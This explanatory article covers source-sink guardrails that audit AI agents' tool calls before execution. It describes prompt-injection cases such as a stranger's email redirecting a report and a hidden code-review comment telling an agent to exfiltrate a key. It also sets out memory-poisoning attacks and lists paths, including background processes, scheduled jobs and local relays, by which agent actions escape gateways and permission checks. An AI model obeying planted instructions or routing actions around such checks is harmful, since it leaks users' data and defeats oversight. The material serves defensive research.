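# Source-sink auditing of AI agents' tool calls before they run

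## Why check an agent's tool calls before they run?

AI agents are language models that pursue a task by calling software tools in a loop and reading the results. An agent that reads a stranger's email or web page may carry out instructions it finds there, using permissions its user gave it for something else. Source-sink auditing addresses this weakness with a guardrail, a check outside the agent's model that examines each proposed action before it takes effect. The guardrail records where the action's content came from (its source) and where that content is about to take effect (its sink). It then allows the action, rewrites it, defers it to a person or blocks it.

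### From a request to an action

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, ordinary software that passes text to the model, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness includes the user's request in the text it sends to the model. The model then outputs either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a closing message. OpenAI counts everything from the request to that message as one turn, however many tool calls it contains. The closing message often matters less than what the agent did before it. The agent may already have rewritten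 files on the user's machine, so a check on the message alone would come too late to prevent those changes.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, write the loop compactly. A tool call is an action a = (f, θ), where f names the tool and θ holds the arguments. At step t the model chooses aₜ from the user's request and the history Hₜ of earlier calls and results. The harness executes the call, obtains an observation oₜ and appends both to the history:

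Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ∥ (aₜ, oₜ)

Text an agent reads at step 3 can still influence its choice at step 30, so a planted instruction does not have to work immediately.

Consider an office assistant whose user types, "Send the July report to Dana." The assistant needs the file and an address, so it searches the user's mailbox. One of the emails that come back is from a stranger, and a line in it tells the assistant to send the report to an outside address instead. The model then writes one of two calls:

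- `send_email(to = Dana's address, attachment = July report)`
- `send_email(to = outside address, attachment = July report)`

The tool and the attachment are the same, and only one argument differs. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can do exactly this, keeping a reasonable tool but changing an address, a URL or a command. A guardrail that checked only the tool's name would not detect the change.

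The sink here is the outgoing message. It is privileged because the assistant is allowed to send mail in the user's name and the stranger is not. A flow is the passage of one piece of content from a source to a sink, and two flows enter this one. The first is the report, which comes from the user's own files. The second is the recipient's address, which comes from either the user's contacts or the stranger's email. Whether the message is safe to send depends on which of these supplied the address.

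The last chance to stop the call is after the model has written it, arguments included, and before the harness hands it to the mail service. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Flow Firewall*, call this "the last safe point" because the content exists but has not yet changed any stored state, invoked a tool or left the system. Under the definition in *ActGuard*, an attack planted as an instruction at step i succeeds if, at some later step t, the action aₜ serves the attacker and the harness actually runs it (Exec(aₜ) = 1). Better training of the model makes the first condition less likely, while a guardrail acts only on the second, by stopping the harness from running the action.

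### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the name indirect prompt injection to attacks that plant instructions in content a model reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. Early worries about manipulated prompts had concerned users who attacked their own chatbot. Greshake and colleagues argued that when an application retrieves web pages or emails and feeds them to a model, the line between data and instructions blurs, and an attacker can steer the model without touching the user's session. In one demonstration, web page text hidden from human visitors influenced the Bing chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. An attacker could also send an email to someone whose assistant processes the inbox.

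Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text to running arbitrary code, and described language models as "vulnerable gatekeepers" to the systems behind them. Their evidence was worked demonstrations, without measured rates, on systems that are now several generations old. But the comparison is still apt, because agents have since gained tools that let untrusted text trigger actions. For example, an assistant that can read and send email can pass an injection on to the next inbox, a possibility the paper raised.

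Prompt injection works because language models operate directly on text and, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *AgentDojo*, lack a formal way to tell instructions from data. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which a value typed into a web form ran as a database command. Developers largely solved it by sending commands and values through separate channels. A language model receives instructions and data in the same text, and it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all of that text, whoever wrote it. For that reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

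That is an unproven judgement about how present models work. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to treat injection as a residual risk that no product removes, and to assume that in the worst case an attacker can directly use any tool the model can call. This advice holds even if the judgement is too pessimistic.

### A source and a sink

In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu make the case for watching an agent's actions. They explain that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An assistant that can send email can leak information if an incoming email misleads it, whereas one with no tools would only produce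 a misleading summary.

Shadwell and Spânu doubt that screening the source is enough, because attacks have changed. Many vendors recommend such screening in the form of what OpenAI calls "AI firewalling", in which an intermediary classifies incoming text as malicious or ordinary. Early attacks were blunt commands, for instance in an edited Wikipedia article, and newer models fall for those less often. Effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. Shadwell and Spânu cite a 2025 email, reported by outside researchers, that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and assures the assistant that it is authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. A filter would have to detect that this story is false to recognise the email as an attack. They call this "the same very difficult problem as detecting a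 lie or misinformation", and the filter often lacks the context to solve it.

In the July report example, Dana might have written an honest email asking for the report at a new address, since people do change addresses. A filter that checks the message on arrival can't determine what the assistant will later do with it. A guardrail at the sink can also check the user's request, the chosen tool, the attachment and the recipient. These may still not settle whether the address is genuine, but the guardrail can then ask the user one specific question.

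OpenAI provides limited data. The restructuring email worked 50% of the time in testing, but that figure covers only one email with one user prompt. The company also reports that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url catches transmissions to third parties when the model doesn't refuse, but it gives no rates for either. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for doubting filters. It tested two, ProtectAI and PIGuard, on tasks where some outside instructions were helpful. Both had trouble telling helpful instructions from malicious ones, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell to nearly zero.

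If an attack needs both a source and a sink, a defender can in principle block it by removing either one, but the task often requires the source. An agent can't summarise an inbox without reading what strangers have sent to it. UT Austin's course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* make the same point about reviewing code from an unknown contributor, where the agent has to read untrusted text to do the task. The slides recommend more scrutiny for sinks that could do more harm. Reading files inside a project and making edits that the user can undo can proceed freely, while uploads and published changes should be stopped for a check every time.

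### Filters, sandboxes and logs

A check before execution differs from input filters, sandboxes and logs in when it acts. An input filter acts when text arrives. A sandbox sets limits in advance on which files a program may open or which servers it may contact, and enforces them regardless of the reason for the access. A log records what happened for someone to read afterwards. The check before execution examines a single tool call after the agent has written it and before it runs. Developers can build the check into the harness as a hook or place it in a gateway between the harness and the tools.

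UT Austin uses one attack to show what each kind of boundary stops. An attacker hides a comment in a proposed code change, instructing AI reviewers to send the user's private login key to an outside server. A file sandbox prevents the reviewer from reading the key, which is stored outside the project. A network sandbox blocks the connection to the unapproved server. A permission prompt asks a person to approve the command before it runs, but this helps only if the person reads it, and people who see many prompts stop reading them. A checkpoint, which is a saved state from which the user can restore files, does not help because restoring files cannot retrieve a key that has already been sent.

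Sandboxes look effective in that case because the job never required the key or the outside server. The July report is harder for them because the user asked the agent to read the report and send mail. Forbidding either action breaks the task, and allowing both lets the misaddressed message out. The sandbox's designers could add a list of approved recipients, but they would then be inspecting the arguments of individual calls, which would make the sandbox a simple guardrail of the kind described here.

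In a 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder discuss "compromise recording", the idea that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace the means of preventing it. For example, an army that knows the enemy has seen its tactical plan can draw up another. They add that computer systems rarely use this approach, because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover the breach and a clever attacker can erase the traces. A log of an agent's tool calls has the further problem that the harm done at many sinks can't be repaired afterwards. A payment may be recoverable, but a confidential report can't be retrieved once it has been emailed to a stranger.

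Records remain useful for finding out what went wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agents' behaviour, covers both work that records an agent's intermediate steps and work that uses such records to constrain the agent while it runs. In source-sink auditing, the same audit record supports the decision whether to run a tool call and stays on file for review.

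Checking a tool call just before it runs makes the agent wait, and every mistaken block stops legitimate work. In *Token-Flow Firewall*, which describes a guardrail named TokenWall, Wang and colleagues argue that the cost of large remote models has led earlier designs to inspect only some actions, or to inspect them after they have run.

### Roots in older computer security

Most of the reasoning behind these guardrails predates language models by decades. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always be invoked, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. The third condition is the hard one to meet today. Anderson judged an operating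 system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions too large to qualify, and the small model that does most of TokenWall's auditing has about four billion parameters. Parameters are not instructions, but nobody can exhaustively test a model of that size either, which is a good reason to leave as much of the decision as possible to ordinary code.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second condition into a general principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. But an agent's harness receives every call from the assistant, whether the idea behind it came from the user or from the stranger's email.

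Checking each access still leaves open what happens to the information afterwards. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), observed that most access controls of the time ignored this, and proposed attaching a security class to every object and stating which classes may flow into which. When a program computes a value from several inputs, the result takes a class that combines theirs:

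class of f(a₁, …, aₙ) = a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ

and the value may enter an object b only if the rules permit a flow from that combined class to the class of b. (On the right-hand side, each aᵢ stands for the class of that input.) Her examples concern secrecy, but the same bookkeeping can track trustworthiness, and the July report calls for both: a confidential file should not go outside the company, and text from a stranger should not choose the recipient. A language model strains the scheme, since it computes each output from everything in its context. Applied strictly, the rule would mark every call after the stranger's email as partly the stranger's.

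The closest case to a hijacked assistant is an accident described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, even though the user did not. Hardy traced the failure to a program that runs "with authority stemming from two sources" and cannot keep them apart. The assistant with the July report has the same problem, because it uses the user's authority to send to an address that someone else supplied. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the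 right to use it, so that users could have named only files they were allowed to write. Text in an email carries no such token, so a guardrail for agents has to infer from other evidence whose wishes a tool call's argument reflects.

### Attack success rate and utility

Experiments on these guardrails often report two measures. Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker reaches their goal, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. A guardrail that blocked every call would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so neither measure is very informative on its own.

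Debenedetti and colleagues give the definitions that many later papers follow. Benign utility is the fraction of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the fraction of attack cases in which the agent solves the user's task and produces no adversarial side effects. Targeted attack success rate is the fraction in which the agent carries out the attacker's intended actions. If the assistant sends the July report to Dana and also to the outside address, the attack has succeeded and the case fails on utility under attack, although Dana has her report. If it sends nothing, both the attack and the user's task have failed. A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence. In their 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, which they attributed to weak models often bungling the attacker's task even after accepting the injection.

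Three benchmarks supply most of the numbers, and they differ in ways that matter for reading them.

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking) and 629 attack cases. The attack cases pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, so they cover only 27 distinct goals. Ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether an attack worked. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. The collection has apparently grown since, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a total of over 900 combinations, so comparing studies requires checking which version each one used.

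AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases, set in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Li and colleagues built it because they found AgentDojo too easy for rigid defences. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, so a defence can look secure simply by holding the agent to its first plan. Every AgentDyn task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as "please log in first". AgentDyn's tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 for AgentDojo's.

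CIK-Bench tests attacks that persist between sessions. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, ran it on a live installation of OpenClaw, a personal agent with full access to its owner's machine, connected to real Gmail and Stripe accounts. An attack typically plants content in the agent's persistent files (its memory, identity settings or installed skills) and triggers the harmful action in a later session. Each model faced 88 cases, 12 of them baselines with nothing planted. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without asking its owner to confirm, which the researchers verified from outside evidence such as the arrival of an email.

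Wang and colleagues used CIK-Bench differently when they tested TokenWall. They ran 88 attack cases and 38 matched benign ones, and had a language model, GPT-5.5, judge whether the content that came through the guardrail could still be acted on at its sink. Their attack success rate therefore reflects GPT-5.5's judgement of what could have happened, whereas the original study counted actual harm.

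## Where can a call be intercepted, and which actions escape the check?

A guardrail can stop only the calls that pass through it. After the model writes `send_email(to = outside address, attachment = July report)`, the call goes through several pieces of software before any mail leaves, and a developer can put a check at each of them. The position of the check determines how much information it has about the call and which of the agent's actions never reach it.

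### From the model's output to the operating system

The harness handles the call first and can immediately apply its own permission rules. Anthropic documents this step for its coding agent, Claude Code, whose harness checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, so a narrow permission cannot undo a broad denial. Developers can also add a hook, a script that runs before the permission prompt and can refuse the call. Ordinary code enforces all of this, so text that misleads the model does not change the rules.

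A harness can instead hand the decision to a separate policy engine running in the same process. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, released in 2026, defines eight points in an agent's run, from start-up to shutdown, at which such an engine can act. Before a tool call, the engine receives the arguments, any security labels on the tool, the results of any classifiers and a snapshot of the session. In Microsoft's worked example, which is close to the July report, a policy checks the recipient's address and blocks email to anyone outside the company. The engine evaluates each check independently, so it can take into account that the agent read a stranger's email three steps earlier only if the harness included that in the snapshot.

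Many tools run in a separate program called a tool server. The harness often connects to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A gateway is a proxy between the harness and the tool server. It can read the whole request, including the recipient's address, but not the conversation that led to it unless the harness sends that too.

A tool has to go through the operating system's kernel to act on files, processes or the network. A check in the kernel can therefore cover programs that the harness has no record of, but it can use only file paths, network addresses and the history of the process. If the assistant sends mail through the company's mail service, the kernel records the same file and the same connection whether the recipient is Dana or the stranger. *AgentSight* (2025) calls this a semantic gap. Application-level traces capture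 what the agent meant to do but miss what happens in other processes, while kernel monitors record the operations without the context to tell a benign task from a malicious one. The paper describes a tool for matching the two kinds of record.

### How Aegis holds a call

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an interceptor, also called Aegis, that a developer can add to an existing agent with two lines of code. Those lines modify the library the agent uses to call its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the modified library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server and pauses the agent until the server responds.

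The server works in three stages:

1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, however deeply nested, down to 32 levels. If it has to stop early, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, which include database injection, access to sensitive files and large transfers to outside addresses.
3. It tests the call against the operator's policies, for example one that forbids any command that changes a database.

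Aegis blocks any call that violates a policy. A high-risk call that violates no policy becomes pending, and all other calls run. While a call is pending, the agent runs no tools and sends nothing to the model. A reviewer sees the tool, its full arguments and the reasons the call was flagged, then allows or blocks it. The library polls for the decision every two seconds for up to five minutes, and Aegis records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

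Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test suite before they ran. It raised six false alarms on 500 benign calls (1.2%), all on legitimate database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an injection. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the automatic check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model usually takes seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

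The attack result is weaker than it looks because Yuan and colleagues took the 48 cases from published techniques and earlier benchmarks, and the software's patterns target the same kinds of technique. The test shows that the software works on known attacks, but they accept that its rules may miss new ones. Even if the 48 cases had been a random sample of real attacks, software with a perfect score could still miss about 6% of such attacks.

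The patterns also check what an argument contains, not where it came from, so they can't distinguish Dana's address from the stranger's. An operator could write a policy that lists approved recipients, but that requires knowing them in advance.

The paper's subtitle begins "No Tool Call Left Unchecked", yet its threat model excludes any call that the agent makes outside the modified library.

### Fifteen paths to an effect

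*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) aims to measure how much a check misses because of its position. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, and eight placements for the check, including no check at all. Three use a gateway, either alone, with direct network traffic blocked, or with that traffic blocked and local tool servers routed through the gateway. Two use the harness's permission step, alone or with a gateway. The last two are a policy engine inside the harness process and enforcement in the kernel.

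For every path and placement, Toyoda and colleagues worked out whether the action reaches the check. The table shows their results for four of the placements. "Blocked" means something other than the policy, such as a network filter, stops the action. "Depends" means the result varies with how the developer connects the parts.

| Path | Gateway alone | Gateway for all tool servers, direct traffic blocked | Harness permission step | Kernel, in principle |
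|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that runs inside the harness and changes only its memory | no | no | yes | no |
| File or network operation by the harness process itself | no | no | no | yes |
| Subprocess started by a tool | no | no | yes | yes |
| Direct network connection | no | blocked | no | yes |
| Request to a relay or database on the same machine | no | no | no | yes |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP | yes | yes | yes | yes |
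| Call to a tool server over input and output pipes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Call to a tool server over another local channel | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | depends | depends | no | yes |
| Delegation to another agent | depends | depends | depends | yes |
| Job handed to a scheduler or system service | no | no | no | depends |
| Background process that outlives its tool call | no | no | no | yes |
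| Effect produced from the model's text without a tool call | no | depends | no | yes |
| MCP request other than a tool call | depends | depends | no | yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | no | no | no | yes |

A gateway alone checks one path, and a gateway that also handles local tool servers checks three. The harness's permission step checks five, as does a policy engine in the same process. The kernel could check 13. Five paths escape every placement outside the kernel: the harness's own operations, requests to local relays, scheduled jobs, background processes and requests from a tool server. None of the eight placements provides complete mediation, the long-standing requirement that every access pass a check. Toyoda and colleagues also classified products already in use and found that most occupy the placements with narrower coverage, especially gateways.

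The list of fifteen paths may be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues derived it from real harnesses, with two AI models proposing and reviewing candidates. Some of the classification is also debatable. They give Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example of operations that a permission step misses, but Anthropic documents permission rules for those tools.

### Why a second check may cover nothing new

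Adding a gateway to a harness that already checks its own calls covers no new paths. The gateway covers only tool-server calls over HTTP, which the harness's permission step already covers. Routing the local tool servers through the gateway adds no coverage either, because the permission step covers those calls too. The five paths that escape each of these checks also escape any combination of them.

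The permission step has the session's context, and the gateway adds the exact request the harness sent, including headers. A policy that uses both can make better decisions about the same set of calls.

Toyoda and colleagues may overstate the point slightly. Their analysis accepts that a gateway alone can check a tool's nested calls, and MCP requests other than tool calls, if the deployment routes them through it. But it lists both as escaping when the same gateway is placed behind a permission step, which seems inconsistent. A gateway deployment that blocks direct network traffic also stops some actions that the permission step would miss, although it doesn't examine them. Neither point helps with the five paths.

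### What the guardscope runs measured

Toyoda and colleagues tested the analysis by running all eight placements on real software. A fixed script of 15 actions drove the harness without a language model, so every run attempted the same actions. Seven were calls to tool servers, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, accessed credentials or connected directly to the network. Before each run, the test issued an action that the guardrail had to refuse and waited for the refusal to appear in the guardrail's log, so that a guardrail that was still starting would not be mistaken for one with a gap.

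An action that never reaches a guardrail's check leaves no entry in its log, and an action that is logged may not have happened as recorded. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that its Agent Governance Toolkit, the gateway in most of these tests, logs what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but doesn't verify the outcome. Guardscope therefore compared each log with an independent record from a sensor in the kernel. It counted an action as bypassed if the kernel record showed it but the log had no matching decision. It confirmed a reported denial only if the kernel record had no trace of the action.

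With the permission step and gateway combined, the guardrails checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. In the kernel run, the guardrail ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one attempt to start a process. The eight actions that bypassed it were all seven tool calls and a direct network transmission of a kind that ActPlane is documented not to monitor.

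A kernel guardrail checks only the operations its developers have hooked, and ActPlane's hooks did not cover the tool calls, so the 13 paths in the table are an upper limit for the kernel. Together, the two runs cover 14 of the 15 actions. In another run, blocking network traffic at the gateway stopped the fifteenth. Toyoda and colleagues did not test all three measures at once, but the results support their advice to combine checks at different layers, such as the harness and the kernel.

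The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls over pipes, operations by the harness itself and direct network connections. The researchers analyzed the other 11 without testing them, including four of the five that escape every check outside the kernel. The kernel result comes from one guardrail, ActPlane, on one version of Linux, because ActPlane failed to load on the other two versions the researchers tried.

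In these results, "checked" means only that a check ran on the action. The policy may be wrong, and even a correctly configured guardrail can approve a request with the wrong content. Microsoft notes that if a developer forgets to load policies, its toolkit allows every action while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed".

### What the kernel gains and loses

The main argument for a check in the kernel is that a tool call may reveal little about its effect. An agent can write a script in one call and run it in another. The second call contains only the command that starts the script, so a check on that call doesn't cover the operations inside it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying Denning's label tracking from 1976 to the programs an agent starts. It attaches labels to processes, files and network endpoints, and the labels spread as data moves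 between them. A process that reads a password file takes on that file's label, and a rule can forbid anything with the label from connecting to an outside server.

ActPlane's "block" rules refuse an operation before it happens, while its "kill" rules end the offending process afterwards and so do not prevent the original effect. Guardscope ran ActPlane in tracepoint mode, which Zheng and colleagues use for observation and killing, so its one denial is not evidence of how well the blocking works.

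Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with three other checks on tool calls, which were a language-model filter, pattern matching and FIDES, a system that tracks the flow of information between tools. They generated 190 sequences of actions from 38 rules in real software projects, such as "run tests before committing", and 114 broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34–40% for the others. All four performed similarly when a tool call broke the rule directly, and ActPlane's lead came mainly from violations inside subprocesses. ActPlane slowed a typical agent workload by 1.9% and a much heavier job, building the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4%.

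These tests involve agents breaking project rules, so the detection rate may not hold for an attacker trying to avoid detection. ActPlane also raised false alarms on 18 of the 76 sequences that complied with the rules, mostly because the rules it received were too broad.

The kernel also has too little information to enforce some rules. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 software projects and found 1,361 policies for agents. About 45% concerned operations that ActPlane's hooks could check, but 38% required reading file contents, which ActPlane does not do. Agents also have trouble interpreting a kernel refusal that comes without an explanation. They went on to comply after 31.4% of detected violations when ActPlane gave no reason, and after 97.7% when it explained the broken rule.

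### Actions that need other protection

When every check sits outside the kernel, a defender has to account for the five escaping paths. Some involve work that continues after the check has finished. For example, approving the start of a background process does not approve each file it opens an hour later. A scheduled job is even harder to account for, because a system service runs it outside the harness's process tree, and an investigator may struggle to connect its effects to the agent. A relay or database on the same machine can act on the agent's behalf, or pass a request onward, through a channel that no gateway monitors.

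The other two paths begin outside what a check on tool calls covers. The harness may itself open a file or a connection while running a tool. A tool server can also reverse the usual direction and send the harness a request, for instance for model output or information from the user.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes similar gaps. The file rules cover the built-in file tools and the shell commands Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens files itself. For such scripts, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which the operating system enforces on shell commands and every process they start. The sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic says the built-in file tools, hooks and local tool servers run outside it. A local tool server can therefore do things that neither the file rules nor the sandbox restricts, even if the harness checked the call that invoked it. Anthropic's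 remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

The *Guardrails* documentation for OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, describes a check that runs before any function tool a developer has defined. The check does not cover tools hosted by OpenAI or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. These exceptions include some of the most privileged sinks an agent can have. By default, the toolkit's checks on the user's request run alongside the model, so the agent may have used a tool before one of them flags the request.

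Even a well-placed check can fail because of an ordinary bug. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 446 published security advisories about the source code of OpenClaw, the personal agent used in CIK-Bench. The faults they discuss include a permission check that runs after the action it should authorise, and a loader that runs an add-on's setup code before the check. Such bugs are serious because the harness holds all of the user's permissions and has no internal barrier to contain a mistake. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for automatic code analysis that found up to 75.1% of the advisories set aside for testing, compared with 13.8% for a standard set of rules run on the same software. The new rules also raised many false alarms on current code, so people still had to review the results.

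Guardscope's start-up test is a simpler way to detect a check that does not work. Before relying on a guardrail, a developer can issue a harmless action that the guardrail must refuse, then confirm from an independent record that the action did not happen.

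## What does a source-sink audit record contain?

When a guardrail holds back `send_email(to = outside address, attachment = July report)`, the call itself contains only an address and a file, either of which could be legitimate. An audit record adds where the content came from, where it is going, what permissions the call would use and what the user asked for. *Token-Flow Firewall* specifies such a record in detail for its guardrail, TokenWall.

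### The five parts of a flow

TokenWall's designers, Wang and colleagues, write a flow as

f = (x, s, t, c, b)

where x is the payload (the content itself), s is the source, t is the sink, c is metadata from the running system and b is the boundary the content is about to cross.

The payload is a sequence of spans, x = ⟨z₁, …, zₙ⟩, each a continuous stretch of text that forms one unit of meaning. TokenWall looks for five types: text that resembles a secret, file paths or network endpoints, recipients and other destinations, clauses that give instructions, and tool arguments. Dividing the payload this way lets the guardrail remove one risky span and keep the rest.

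The metadata covers how far the system trusts the source and which channel the content arrived through. It also includes the type of sink, whether anything will persist after the session, what the tool may do, any outside destination and any sign that the owner authorised the action. The software around the model, rather than the model itself, fills in all of this.

The record lists the boundary separately from the sink because one tool can cross several boundaries. Writing a draft to a scratch file changes little, but writing the same text to a memory file that the agent reads at every start-up affects all later sessions. Wang and colleagues name five boundaries: context, authority, execution, persistence and disclosure.

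### Context, authority and capability flows

TokenWall creates a record whenever content is about to affect a protected sink and sorts flows into three kinds. In a context flow, content is about to enter what the agent reasons over or remembers, such as its working context, memory or installed skills. An authority flow may change who the agent acts for, which identity or session it is bound to, or where later outputs and approvals go. In a capability flow, content is about to be used in an action or released to the outside, such as in a shell command, a file operation or a message.

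The attack on the July report involves at least two flows. First, the stranger's email enters the agent's context with the planted instruction still readable. The later tool call is a capability flow, and by then only the address remains. The call is arguably an authority flow too, since authority flows include changes of recipient. This overlap matters because TokenWall's auditor applies different criteria to each kind of flow, and the definitions don't settle which criteria apply to this call.

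The first flow needs its own record because attacks can pass through memory. Suppose the stranger's email persuades the agent to save a note that reports should go to the outside address. Unless the memory file keeps the note's origin, the record of a call next month will list the agent's own memory as the source, which looks far more trustworthy than a stranger's email.

### From a pending call to a record

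TokenWall captures the flow at the last safe point, before the call runs. It then translates the names of sources and sinks into fixed labels, so one rule about outgoing messages can cover both an email tool and a chat tool. It also attaches the relevant permissions, splits the payload into spans, and uses ordinary parsing code to extract explicit evidence, such as passwords, destinations, writes to memory and destructive operations.

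The auditor, normally a small language model on the same machine, receives a compact version of the record. This version contains the kind of flow, the boundary, details of the source and sink, the spans, the evidence and a short summary of what the owner wants, but not the session history. This makes auditing faster and exposes less private material, but it can remove the explanation for an odd-looking call. If Dana gave her new address in a conversation an hour ago, that information reaches the auditor only if the software recorded it as an authorisation.

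TokenWall may summarise the owner's intent only from the owner's explicit requests and trusted signals from the system. If it summarised everything in the agent's context, the stranger's line could become "the user wants the July report sent to the outside address". The call would then match the stated intent, because the attacker would have written both. TokenWall therefore records web pages, retrieved documents and tool results as evidence to examine, never as intent.

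This rule makes actions harder to judge when the user delegates a decision. If the user says "do whatever Dana's email asks", the details of the task are only in the email, which the summary is not allowed to use. The summary can record that the user delegated something to Dana's email, but the auditor has to judge from the evidence whether this particular action was part of it.

TokenWall also keeps the original payload unchanged. If the auditor proposes a safer wording, the software treats it as a separate candidate and compares it with the original before accepting it. A rewrite may remove or mask risky text, but it may not add facts, widen permissions or change the user's goal. Overwriting the original would prevent this comparison and destroy the evidence of what the agent first tried to do.

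Wang and colleagues tested many variations of the auditor and its output, but they did not remove fields from its input record, so it is unclear how much each field contributes to TokenWall's results.

### The 13 precheck codes

Before the auditor reads a record, an ordinary program runs a precheck that searches the record for known patterns and attaches a code to each match. The 13 codes fall roughly into four groups.

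| Concern | Codes | Examples of what they match |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | `CRED_SECRET`, `PII_CONTACT`, `FINANCIAL_DATA`, `SENSITIVE_FILE_PATH` | Passwords and keys; email addresses and passport numbers; bank details and invoices; credential files |
| Destination and authority | `EXTERNAL_SINK`, `PRIVATE_ENDPOINT`, `RECIPIENT_AMBIGUITY`, `AUTHORITY_CROSSING` | Outside email and uploads; internal network addresses; unknown or "usual" recipients; changes of permission or destination |
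| Text that may steer the agent | `PROMPT_CONTROL`, `TOOL_OUTPUT_POISONING`, `ENCODED_PAYLOAD`, `PERSISTENT_CONTEXT_UNTRUSTED` | Attempts to override instructions; tool results that contain instructions; long encoded strings; writes to memory, identity or skills |
| Damaging effects | `DANGEROUS_SIDE_EFFECT` | Deletions, refunds, cancellations, granting or revoking access |

Eleven of the codes are soft: they only add evidence for the auditor, so even sending a password to an outside server does not trigger an automatic block. The other two, `PRIVATE_ENDPOINT` and `DANGEROUS_SIDE_EFFECT`, can stop a flow before it reaches any model. `PRIVATE_ENDPOINT` stops a flow that would connect an internal address to a sink that runs code or discloses data. `DANGEROUS_SIDE_EFFECT` stops a destructive or irreversible action that has no authorisation.

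The second rule depends on accurate metadata. The precheck blocks a deletion the owner wanted if the software loses the owner's approval, and it allows an unapproved deletion if the software wrongly marks it as approved.

### The July report as a record

The table fills in TokenWall's fields for the misaddressed email, with invented values.

| Field | Value | What an auditor can notice |
|---|---|---|
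| Kind of flow | Capability | The agent is about to act, not only to read |
| Boundary (b) | Disclosure, from the user's files to an outside mailbox | Nobody can recall the report once it has gone |
| Source (s) | Email from an unknown sender, returned by a mailbox search; untrusted | A stranger supplied the address |
| Sink (t) | Outgoing message through `send_email` | The call would use a permission the stranger lacks |
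| Payload (x) | Recipient: outside address. Attachment: July report | The attachment fits the request, so only the recipient is in doubt |
| Session and persistence | Current session; nothing saved | No memory file will need cleaning up |
| Permission and action type | May send mail as the user; send | The permission covers any recipient, so it can't settle the matter |
| External destination | Address outside the company | A confidential file is leaving the company |
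| Authorisation | None for this address | The user has not approved a change of recipient |
| Intent summary | Send the July report to Dana | The user named a different recipient |
| Precheck codes | `EXTERNAL_SINK`, `PII_CONTACT`, `RECIPIENT_AMBIGUITY` | No hard code applies, so the auditor has to decide |
| Original payload | Exact copy of the call | A reviewer can compare any rewrite with it |

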